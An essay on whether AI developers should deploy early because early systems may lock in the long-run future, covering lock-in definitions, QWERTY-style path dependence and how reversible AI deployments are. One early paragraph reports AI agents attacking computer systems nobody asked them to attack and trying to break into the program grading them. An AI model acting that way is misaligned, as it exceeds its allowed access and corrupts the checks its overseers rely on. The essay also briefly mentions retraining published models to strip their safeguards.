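# Early AI deployment, lock-in and the pressure to move before safety is understood

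## The argument about timing, and what it means for an outcome to be locked in

Some people who build or govern artificial intelligence (AI) believe that the first very capable systems to be deployed will settle important features of the future for a long time. They often conclude that a careful company or state must not fall behind, even if keeping up means acting before anyone understands the risks. Others share this belief but conclude that if nobody can undo the first deployments, it is better to wait until people know more. Companies and governments face this choice each time they decide how quickly to build and release the next system.

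### AI models, deployment and alignment

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights, first using huge amounts of text and other data (pretraining) and then using examples and scores that reward useful behaviour. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many current models work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, including writing code and using other software. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

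Deployment means putting an AI system to real use. A company can use a model internally, for example to write its code, sell access through a hosted service that keeps the weights on machines it controls, or publish the weights. It can shut down a hosted service, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have copied. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper that brings social science to the debate about AI risk, cites the split between open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, and closed services, such as GPT-4, as an example of early decisions that already shape how people govern and adopt AI. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less harm.

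Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, and a model can learn to score well without acquiring the intended goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, wrote that humanity knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling people, and that nobody had a solution. The problem remains, and in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats the episode as a warning to the whole industry. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, adds that similar but milder incidents have happened at his own company.

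Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at virtually every task. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026) reports that President Trump issued an executive order in September 2026 rebranding AI across federal agencies as "super intelligence". A federal document that uses the phrase may therefore be about ordinary software.

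In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei thinks this has drastically sped up AI progress since roughly the summer of 2026. If he is right, much stronger systems could follow soon after the first ones that matter, which is part of why the argument about timing has become heated.

### The case for deploying early

People usually state this case in pieces. Put together, it has five premises:

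1. Some important features of the long-run future will become fixed within a short period.
2. What people deploy early in that period decides how those features turn out.
3. Whoever leads at that time has an outsized say in the result.
4. If a careful actor waits, a worse one takes its place.
5. Pre-emption, meaning that a rival deploys first while the careful actor waits, costs more than a deployment whose risks nobody yet understands.

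The conclusion is that a careful actor should deploy early, or at least keep level with its rivals.

The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the first premise by comparing history to molten glass, which people can still blow into many shapes but which may at some point cool and set (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) gives a more specific reason to expect AI to bring this about, namely that leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would need far fewer human supporters. The premise also implies a decisive window, a period in which action affects the long run far more than the same action would later.

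Someone can accept premise 1 and still reject premise 2. A treaty, a war or the values that most people hold might fix the outcome instead, and the first generation of deployed systems might have as little lasting effect as the first generation of any other product.

A lead is how many months of progress one developer or state is ahead of the next, and leads are small. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, by Amodei's estimate of November 2026, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Premise 3 therefore depends on some process that turns a gap of months into a lasting one. A report by RAND, an American research institute, calls one candidate a "decisive economic advantage": better AI, wider deployment and reinvested profits reinforce one another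 until the gap grows by itself. A decisive strategic advantage is stronger, because it is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

The premise also depends on the leader being able to control what it deploys. A developer whose system is misaligned has no outsized influence, because the system pursues goals the developer did not choose. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if people keep building more capable systems without progress on alignment, humans could be permanently disempowered. So premise 3 may be false for a careful actor that has not solved alignment, however far ahead it is.

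Premise 4 combines two claims that need separate evidence: that a rival will reach the same point during the wait, and that the rival is worse, either because it takes fewer precautions or because it has worse aims. Amodei relies on the concern about aims in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Among companies, the worry is more often about precautions. Economists would call the result competitive pressure, a reason to deploy earlier or less carefully that exists only because of rivals.

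Premise 5 compares two dangers, and the one on the careful actor's own side is considerable. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in February 2026 that the gap between the pace of progress and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "remains a critical challenge" (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

### Why the first two premises also support waiting

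If early deployments fix the future, their mistakes last too, and people would be making those mistakes when they know least about the technology. Anyone who accepts premises 1 and 2, and who expects to learn something useful by waiting, has a reason to wait.

A little arithmetic shows where the two sides part. Suppose a careful developer can deploy now or in a year. If it deploys now, its system fixes a bad outcome with probability *p*. If it waits and still goes first, the probability falls to *q*, because safety research has had a year to help. But while it waits a rival deploys first with probability *r*, and the rival's system fixes a bad outcome with probability *s*. Waiting then ends badly with probability *rs* + (1 − *r*)*q*, so deploying now is the better choice only if

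*p* < *rs* + (1 − *r*)*q*.

With made-up values of 20% for *p*, 10% for *q* and 40% for *s*, the inequality holds when *r* is above one third. Waiting is always better if the rival is certain not to move, but it is worse if the rival is certain to move and is more dangerous than the careful developer is today.

The inequality omits the severity of a bad outcome because it would multiply both sides equally. Premises 1 and 2 increase that severity, so they make the decision more important without affecting which choice is better. The two sides would no longer scale together if a rival's bad outcome would be worse than the careful developer's own, but that is a version of premise 5. The calculation also assumes premise 3, that a developer who deploys first shuts the rival out. If that is false, deploying early adds the developer's own risk to the rival's instead of replacing it. The dispute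 therefore depends on premises 3 to 5.

Writing in late 2026, Amodei accepts both halves of the dilemma: declining to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and building it too fast is reckless. He rejects a pause but asks for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He says his company's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to get rivals to copy responsible practices, and he objects to reading it as a race to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He has changed his mind about the value of waiting. He thought a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now he thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

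Eli Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The two men disagree about how fast *q* falls with time and how much a government can reduce *r* through negotiation. Neither argument requires a position on premises 1 and 2.

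### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Both sides talk about outcomes becoming fixed, or locked in, but the term has several meanings. Social scientists often pair it with path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. *Why do we need social singularity?* uses path dependence to explain how history channels a development, and lock-in to name the processes that make a choice hard to reverse once it has taken hold. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a paper on the environmental risks of AI, defines the terms slightly differently: path dependence can mean only that a past choice makes a later one more expensive, while lock-in is the stricter case in which the alternatives are effectively out of reach. In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a machine-learning conference paper, "AI Lock-In" means dependence on AI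 services, with examples ranging from people who lose skills to countries whose infrastructure fails when a service stops.

That last condition could be very serious and still have no bearing on premise 1. A country might depend heavily on one AI provider and have replaced it within twenty years. The argument about timing needs a concept that is about the long run, and Finnveden and colleagues supply one. On their definition a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if two things hold:

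- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

They use "lock-in" mostly for features that matter at least somewhat for humanity's long-term future. They worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They still count lock-in that eventually ends, provided it lasts for millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is. They argue that AGI would make such lock-in feasible, but say explicitly that they are making few claims about how likely it is.

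An example with numbers makes the definition easier to handle. Suppose that four kinds of regime could end up governing the world, each with a 25% chance. Then something happens, perhaps one state deploys AGI well before the others, and the chance of one regime rises to 90% while each of the other three drops to about 3.3%. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which has the bit as its unit. To find it, multiply each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse and add up the results:

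*H* = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*).

Before the event this gives 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, the uncertainty of two coin tosses. Afterwards it gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 3 × 0.033 × 4.907, or about 0.63 bits, less than one toss. The number of equally likely regimes that would produce the same uncertainty falls from four to about one and a half. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three unlikely regimes, so they still matter to anyone who hopes for or fears an unlikely outcome.

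The definition does not prescribe a measure, so entropy is only one possible choice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) also uses entropy, but to study something narrower, the irreversible entrenchment of a belief in a group of people and AI systems who learn from one another. In its model, the outcome depends on the number of agents *N* and on two levels of trust between humans and AI, λ₁ and λ₂. When (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9, the simulated groups converged on the truth. When it was 1.1, all fifteen runs converged on something false. A group can settle in either case, so knowing that it has settled does not tell us whether it settled well. Similarly, knowing that a regime is locked in does not tell us whether it is a good one. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people might want to make some things, such as basic human rights, predictably true for a very long time.

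A definition of lock-in that refers to uncertainty must also specify whose uncertainty counts. If a spy finds out that one state's AI programme is far ahead of the rest, she becomes much surer who will win, but her discovery has locked nothing in. Finnveden and colleagues deal with a similar problem by defining stability in terms of the forecast of a "hyper-informed observer". This observer has watched millions of similar civilisations, and treats as random only things that are effectively unpredictable, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people. If the uncertainty in the definition of lock-in is also this observer's, the spy's discovery doesn't count as lock-in, because the observer already knew which state was ahead.

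### Why MacAskill prefers "persistent path-dependence"

MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he treats persistent path-dependence as the central concept. His topic is the objection that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over very long periods, with extinction as the only exception. To answer it he looks for effects that meet three conditions:

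1. They are path-dependent: they could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently.
2. They are extremely persistent: they should last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, assuming that this is long.
3. They have a predictable influence on the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

He objects to the term "lock-in" partly because it suggests a state nobody *can* leave, whereas many of the cases he cares about involve people who could leave and will not. Defining it as any state that very probably persists also works poorly. In a note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that includes the essay, he imagines a pleasant, common-sense utopia that lasts for thousands of years. Few people would call that society locked in, but described coarsely enough it is a single persisting state. A strict reading of "persists",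 however, wrongly excludes a society caught forever in a cycle of boom and bust. The definition by uncertainty avoids these problems, but in his view it makes lock-in "basically just a large amount of predictable path-dependence", and he keeps the word only as shorthand for that. He adds that it caused a lot of confusion while he was drafting the essay.

The two notions disagree in some cases, and one of these matters for a race because it is often what people who worry about being overtaken fear. Suppose one regime has a 90% chance of prevailing, and an outsider's surprise deployment shifts that 90% to a different regime. Entropy is 0.63 bits both before and after. Because uncertainty has not fallen, the event is not a lock-in under the definition by uncertainty, but it can meet all three of MacAskill's conditions if the second regime is much worse than the first.

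The third condition also depends on how good the possible outcomes are, which entropy ignores. If all four regimes would give people equally good lives, uncertainty about which one wins could fall to zero without mattering much. MacAskill accordingly states his own estimate in terms of value. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI.

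### Irreversibility, persistence and inevitability

A change is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or prohibitively difficult. The philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in in similar terms, as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid his wording because it requires specifying who has which options, which is hard to do with designed minds. For example, an AI system built to enforce a constitution might be physically able to repeal it but have no inclination to do so.

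A human ruler can also cause lock-in by being unwilling to change course. A dictator who controls the whole world and expects to live indefinitely could hold elections tomorrow, so his rule is reversible from his point of view. But if he is very unlikely to hold them, the range of probable futures has shrunk and lock-in has occurred. How much the range has shrunk depends on the dictator. MacAskill allows that one might later cede power or think hard about his values, which would leave more futures open, but expects dictators to be worse than average at both.

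It is far more common for an action to be irreversible without locking in an outcome. A company that publishes the weights of a mediocre model can never take them back, but if nobody uses the model two years later, the long-run future is about as open as it was before the release. Some arguments for waiting are weak here because they go from "we cannot undo this release" to "this release fixes the future" without explaining why the second follows from the first.

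A claim about lock-in has to name the feature that is locked in. This applies even to human extinction, which is irreversible, is one of the examples Finnveden and colleagues give, and looks like the clearest case. MacAskill thinks that if people died out and most other mammals did not, it is more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would at some point settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. Together, these figures leave less than a one in four chance that the region stays empty. On these very speculative numbers, extinction would rule out a human future but leave it quite uncertain whether the region would have any civilisation.

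Lock-in is also different from persistence. The pyramids of Giza have kept their shape for about 4,500 years, but they are a poor example of lock-in because humanity's future does not depend on their shape, and 4,500 years is short compared with the millions that Finnveden and colleagues have in mind. Lock-in can also occur with very little persistence, and this case is more important here. MacAskill asks what would follow if either the United States or China became the dominant power after the creation of aligned superintelligence. The winner's system of government might then change dramatically, perhaps many times, but which country won could still affect how good the future is over the long run.

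Some outcomes would come about whatever anyone did. Finnveden and colleagues list some views on which the long run is already more or less determined: humanity will almost certainly be extinct within a million years, evolutionary pressure will turn everything into maximal reproduction, or moral reflection will lead all intelligent life to the same goal. If one of these is true, the hyper-informed observer has little uncertainty about the outcome today, and no deployment can reduce it much. On another view, the choices of intelligent beings will never become predictable, so nothing ever locks in. Premises 1 and 2 depend on a fifth possibility, that society can become stable in many different forms and that early events decide which. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this kind of stability is feasible, but they concede that one could reasonably think any of the predetermined outcomes probable.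 Anyone who does has grounds to doubt premise 2 even before considering rivals.

### What the definition leaves vague

"Notable", "significantly" and "non-trivial" have no agreed thresholds, and MacAskill says outright that there is no bright line. In the example of the four regimes, the losing three keep about 3.3% each. If anything under 5% is trivial, only one possibility remains and the event is clearly lock-in. If the threshold is 1%, all four possibilities remain, and it is doubtful whether the event meets the second half of the definition. Less dramatic events are harder to classify. A shift from 25% each to 40% for one regime and 20% for each of the others lowers entropy only from 2 bits to 1.92, and few people would call that lock-in. At 70% for one and 10% for each of the others, entropy is 1.36 bits, and reasonable people could disagree.

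The result also depends on how finely we sort the outcomes. Suppose the regime that rises to 90% is a tolerant one, under which society could develop in sixteen equally likely ways that all matter, while the other three regimes each allow only one. If we count those sixteen separately, uncertainty rises from 3 bits before the event to about 4.2 bits after it. The event that fixed the form of government has therefore made the long-run future less certain. A developer that says it wants to get ahead to keep the future open is claiming something like this, and the claim is coherent, whether or not it is likely to come true.

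Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that their definition does not distinguish between a rash decision to entrench one person's current opinions and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. Lock-in also need not happen at a single moment. An institution might first make itself stable for a few decades, use that time to secure a few hundred years of stability, and keep extending it, in which case the "short period" of premise 1 has no obvious end.

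Lock-in comes in degrees, so premise 1 can be a weak or a strong claim, and people can switch between the two without noticing. One can fairly easily argue that AI systems deployed in the next few years will narrow the range of likely futures somewhat. But the narrowing would have to be large to justify deploying a system whose risks nobody understands, or giving up its benefits for many years.

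## How ordinary technologies become hard to replace

Premise 2 of the case for deploying early is that the first deployments determine lasting features of the future. Since the 1980s, economists have debated a more modest version of this claim, that a product can keep a market because it came early, even when something better is available. Their simple model and handful of disputed cases help in judging how much an early AI deployment can determine.

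### How a small lead can decide a market

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), later published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The model depends on increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to the next buyer as more people use it. This happens because makers learn from experience how to improve the technology, and users often benefit from using the same one as other people.

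Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, to replace a worn-out machine, and each must immediately choose technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. An A-lover values A at 10 and B at 8, a B-lover does the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everybody. At first, people follow their own taste. When A leads by one adopter, a B-lover still prefers B. When it leads by two, she is indifferent, and we can assume she still chooses B. When it leads by three, even she prefers A. Every later buyer then chooses A, which increases its lead.

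Until one side is three ahead, each new buyer moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. Write *P*(*d*) for the chance that A wins when it leads by *d*. Then

*P*(*d*) = ½ *P*(*d* + 1) + ½ *P*(*d* − 1),

with *P*(3) = 1 and *P*(−3) = 0. Only a straight line satisfies these conditions, so *P*(*d*) = (*d* + 3)/6. The average number of further buyers before the contest is over is (3 − *d*)(3 + *d*).

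| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Further buyers before it is settled, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

So a single extra sale gives A a two-thirds chance of taking the whole market. The exact figure depends on how indifferent buyers choose. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement for people who build computer simulations, they toss a coin, and A's chance rises to five-sevenths.

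Economists also call this outcome lock-in, but it concerns a market rather than the long-run future, so "entrenchment" is a less confusing word. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one. The worse technology can also win. In another of Arthur's examples, the first buyer gets a benefit of 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and is better for everyone once more than thirty people have it. Buyers who consider only what each technology offers today all choose A, so B never gets that many users.

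Entrenchment also becomes more expensive to reverse as A's lead grows. When A leads by three buyers, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 is enough to win back the next B-lover. After another hundred buyers choose A, its lead is 103 and the subsidy has to be more than 101.

These results depend on returns that keep increasing. If a technology gets less attractive as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out, the market splits. Arthur notes that two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of adoption level off. Some of his other assumptions fit AI badly. He assumes that buyers can never wait or change their minds, and that nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract early users. A company that pays for AI by the month can reconsider every month, and AI providers set their own prices.

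The theory has nevertheless influenced the technology industry. According to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*, Silicon Valley had embraced it by the 1990s, and it is standard for technology markets. It would give anyone who learned business there a reason to fear coming second.

### The argument about the typewriter keyboard

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David made famous with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early typewriter largely to stop the metal typebars from jamming. The arms manufacturer E. Remington and Sons took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. The typewriter had little success at first. David estimates that the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon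 made machines without typebars, which didn't need QWERTY, and some used a layout that put the letters needed for over 70% of English words in the main row. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David gives three reasons. First, keyboards and typists' skills had to match, so employers wanted the machine most typists knew, and typists wanted to learn the machine most employers had. Second, each new QWERTY typist therefore made the whole system cheaper for the next user. Third, typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could change theirs at little cost, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. He thought the industry had settled on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a wartime US Navy experiment with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to the Navy's results, the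 gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work.

Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They later tracked down the Navy's report and described it in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in the magazine Reason. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's layout and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, while eighteen who took further training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the starting scores was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, was a Navy officer at the time and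 reportedly ran the experiment himself. The Library of Congress (2023) recounts that the federal government announced a new test in January 1956 and decided within a few months to stay with QWERTY.

The criticism of the Navy study is convincing. It removes the evidence that QWERTY was a bad result, but leaves David's account of how the market converged on it mostly intact. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found Dvorak's layout about 2% to 6% better. If that is right, a typist might reasonably decide that relearning to type is not worth it, and QWERTY's survival is little evidence of what would happen if the alternative were twice as good.

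Liebowitz and Margolis generalise the point in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, where they distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Two video formats might be equally good, with one of them winning by luck.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when it was made.
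- **Third degree:** people knew of a better alternative and could have had it at a cost worth paying, but they did not get it.

They argue that only a third-degree case shows a market making an avoidable error, and that such cases should be rare because somebody can usually profit by preventing them. In the example where B becomes better after thirty adoptions, an owner of B who knows this can pay the first buyers to choose it and recover the money from later ones. Hossain and Morgan tested for the effect in a laboratory in 2009 and found no case of a market staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), though a short experiment cannot reproduce decades of habit. Foresight can also favor lock-in, because buyers who expect A to win have a reason to choose it now. Arthur found that rational expectations can strengthen the tendency toward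 lock-in.

Requiring a known and attainable alternative makes sense when deciding whether a government should overrule a market. It is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to deploy a system whose risks it doesn't understand. If the system turned out to be flawed, deploying it would probably be a second-degree mistake, which Liebowitz and Margolis count as efficient given what people knew at the time. But how much people know depends partly on when they choose. If another year of testing would have revealed the flaw, the developer could have avoided the mistake by waiting, even though nobody could have named the better alternative on the day of the release.

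### Being first and having a lasting design

The history of video recorders shows how quickly a company can lose a head start, even in a market where compatibility matters. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. The rival VHS format, developed by JVC, went on sale there in the summer of 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this mostly to VHS's larger cassette, whose extra tape allowed VHS to offer four-hour recordings when Betamax extended its limit to two hours.

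Sony's experience seems to be fairly common. The marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories for *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993). Earlier studies had often relied on surviving companies to say who came first, which left out pioneers that went bankrupt and let successful latecomers claim to have been first. Golder and Tellis used accounts written at the time and found that 47% of pioneers failed and that pioneers' average market share was only 10%. The companies that led the market in its early growth phase had an average share almost three times as large, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

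This is evidence against a simple rule that whoever deploys first wins. It is weaker evidence about whether early designs last, because a design can outlive its maker's lead. Typewriter companies that competed with Remington helped spread its keyboard. The distinction matters to the case for deploying early because premise 2 depends on early choices lasting, while premise 3 depends on whoever is ahead getting its way. An AI company might lose most of its customers to competitors that had copied its methods, interfaces and approach to safety, whether careful or careless.

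A design is most likely to last when it is built into expensive equipment. The US Navy developed the light-water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water, for submarines, and most of the world's nuclear power reactors now use this design. The economist Robin Cowan, in his thesis *Backing the Wrong Horse*, cites mounting evidence that it is inferior to others. In his simulations of competing technologies that improve with use, stronger learning effects made the market settle on one technology sooner and made that technology more likely to be an inferior one. In a related model, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, each trial improves a technology and reveals more about how good it is. Private buyers explore too little because a buyer who tries an unfamiliar technology bears the cost while everyone learns from the result. In principle, a central planner could pay for more experiments before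 the market settles, and Liebowitz and Margolis accept that settling after too little exploration would be an avoidable error.

It is hard to say whether light-water reactors were the wrong choice, since the alternatives never had the same money or decades of operating experience. The same difficulty will arise with AI if one way of building systems takes over, because researchers will know far more about its faults, and how to fix them, than about the faults of the methods they dropped.

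### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the resulting problem for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot yet foresee which of its effects will be harmful. By the time they can see the harm, the technology is so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive. The subsidy in Arthur's model is likewise smallest early on, before anyone has a reason to pay it.

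Both sides of the argument about timing can cite the Collingridge dilemma. Someone who wants to wait can say that changes are easiest to make early and that people should not waste that period. Someone who wants to deploy can reply that many effects only become visible through use, so waiting teaches little. Collingridge himself advised favoring technologies and decisions that people can correct when they turn out to be wrong. He would therefore have wanted to know how hard a particular deployment is to undo, as well as when it happens.

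### How far people can undo an AI deployment

A model that a company hosts on its own machines is the easiest to withdraw, but customers may object. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner and protested, and within days the company gave paying subscribers access to it again. Their resistance delayed the model's retirement from ChatGPT by about six months, until February 2026, when by OpenAI's own count only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day. A company that had found a dangerous flaw would have a much stronger reason to hold firm, but the episode suggests that it would still face a backlash from users.

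Business customers are also free to leave, but most don't. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic and so has an interest in the answer, surveyed companies that build products on AI models. Only 11% had switched provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%. Low switching protects a leader much less in a quickly growing market, because new customers and projects can go elsewhere. These figures suggest that customers typically use a hosted model for months and stay with a provider for perhaps years, neither of which is long enough for premise 2.

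A model becomes harder to remove once an institution has built it into its work. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994), David compares the channels and codes that organisations use for information to long-lived capital equipment. A benefits office that uses a model to sort applications, for example, might rewrite its forms to suit the model, connect it to its records, and stop training people to do the sorting. The office could replace the model in a few weeks by sending the same requests to another provider, but it would need years to go back to working without one, because it would have to hire and train staff to sort applications again.

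So the use of some AI model to do the sorting becomes entrenched, even as individual models come and go. Arthur thought that the most common real case was a technology that suits the conditions of its time, but stays in place when they change because everything around it has already adapted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN, which dates from the 1950s, and the narrow gauge of British railways. Going by cases like these, an institution's reliance on AI could last for decades. This reliance would also give the institution a reason to resist shutting down a whole class of models. If every available model shared a flaw, switching providers would not help.

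Published weights are an extreme case because nobody can recall them. Ordinary users may abandon a published model within a year or two, but anyone with a copy can still use it, including people who retrain it to ignore its safeguards. If the model can help someone carry out a new kind of attack, the danger lasts until defences against that attack are good enough, even if the developer releases a safer model in the meantime. A developer can start with a hosted service and publish the weights later, but once it has published them it cannot go back to hosted access only, which is a good argument for treating publication separately from other kinds of deployment.

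### What remains after a model is gone

A company can delete a model without undoing its effect on what people believe. Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and their co-authors look for such an effect in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Their simulated groups settled on the truth or on something false depending on how much people and AI trusted one another.

The false beliefs come from a feedback loop, which can arise even if everyone reasons carefully from what they see. Each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements of some true quantity and tells the AI their updated belief. The AI treats every report as fresh evidence, and the person then treats the AI's answer as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects their own earlier opinion. Each round trip multiplies the confidence that comes from this echo by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, the product that decided how the simulations ended. *N* − 1 is the number of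 users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. With 100 users, the factor is exactly 1 if both weights are 0.1, and 4 if both are 0.2. Real measurements add to confidence at a steady rate, so when the factor is above 1, the echo eventually outweighs them. The result depends on nobody noticing the double counting. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to trust each report less as a group grows, so a large number of users does not guarantee false beliefs.

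They then simulated the loop with language models. A hundred agents, all running on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano, started with opinions on one of four contested topics from an internet forum. In each round they consulted an "authority" that seemed to be an expert but only summarised the agents' views. On all four topics, opinions became less diverse and gathered near one end of a 0-to-1 scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The simulation demonstrates what could happen, but it is fairly artificial. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. Every role also used the same model, so some of the agreement could come from that model's leanings.

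The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 840,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were, and focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They reasoned that if the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model, because the newer version had learned from more recent human data.

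The results are mixed. Diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three version switches with data, although other measures of diversity gave ambiguous results for one of them. To check whether the change was due to different people using the site, the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users. The estimated effect of an update on diversity was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two, not including the main measure (*p* = 0.07). The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they are not yet sure why the drops occur.

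The study is also limited as evidence for premise 2 because it tests whether people's messages become more alike after a model update, which could happen without any early model having a lasting effect. Showing that early models matter more than later ones would require finding beliefs that people took from a first-generation model and still held after years of using its successors. WildChat covers only one year, so it cannot show this.

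Early models can also influence later ones through their training data. People post what a model writes, developers collect text from the internet, and the next model learns from some of it. Qiu and colleagues cite work showing that training on such text can make models worse, which gives developers a reason to filter it out. Little of the first model's character will survive if they filter well, but otherwise withdrawing the model will not fully undo its deployment, because its successors will already have learned part of its behaviour. Of the mechanisms in this section, this one comes closest to making an early deployment last beyond a few decades, though the evidence for it is thin so far. The others all leave people free to switch once something sufficiently better comes along, and AI models have been improving much faster than keyboards did.

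## How advanced AI could fix values and institutions for very long periods

Institutions change because they depend on people, who die, disagree and change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could end this dependence. They claim that once AGI exists, it would be feasible to store detailed values without losing any information, build institutions of AI systems that faithfully act on those values, and protect such an institution for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Premise 1 of the case for deploying early needs something of this kind, because people remain free to switch to a different keyboard or reactor design.

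MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives a concrete example in which one country, company or alliance has become the world's dominant military power and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution, gives that AGI authority over every AI system in the police and armed forces, and stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places. As the police and military systems learn and change, the original AGI checks that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

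### Storing a goal without loss

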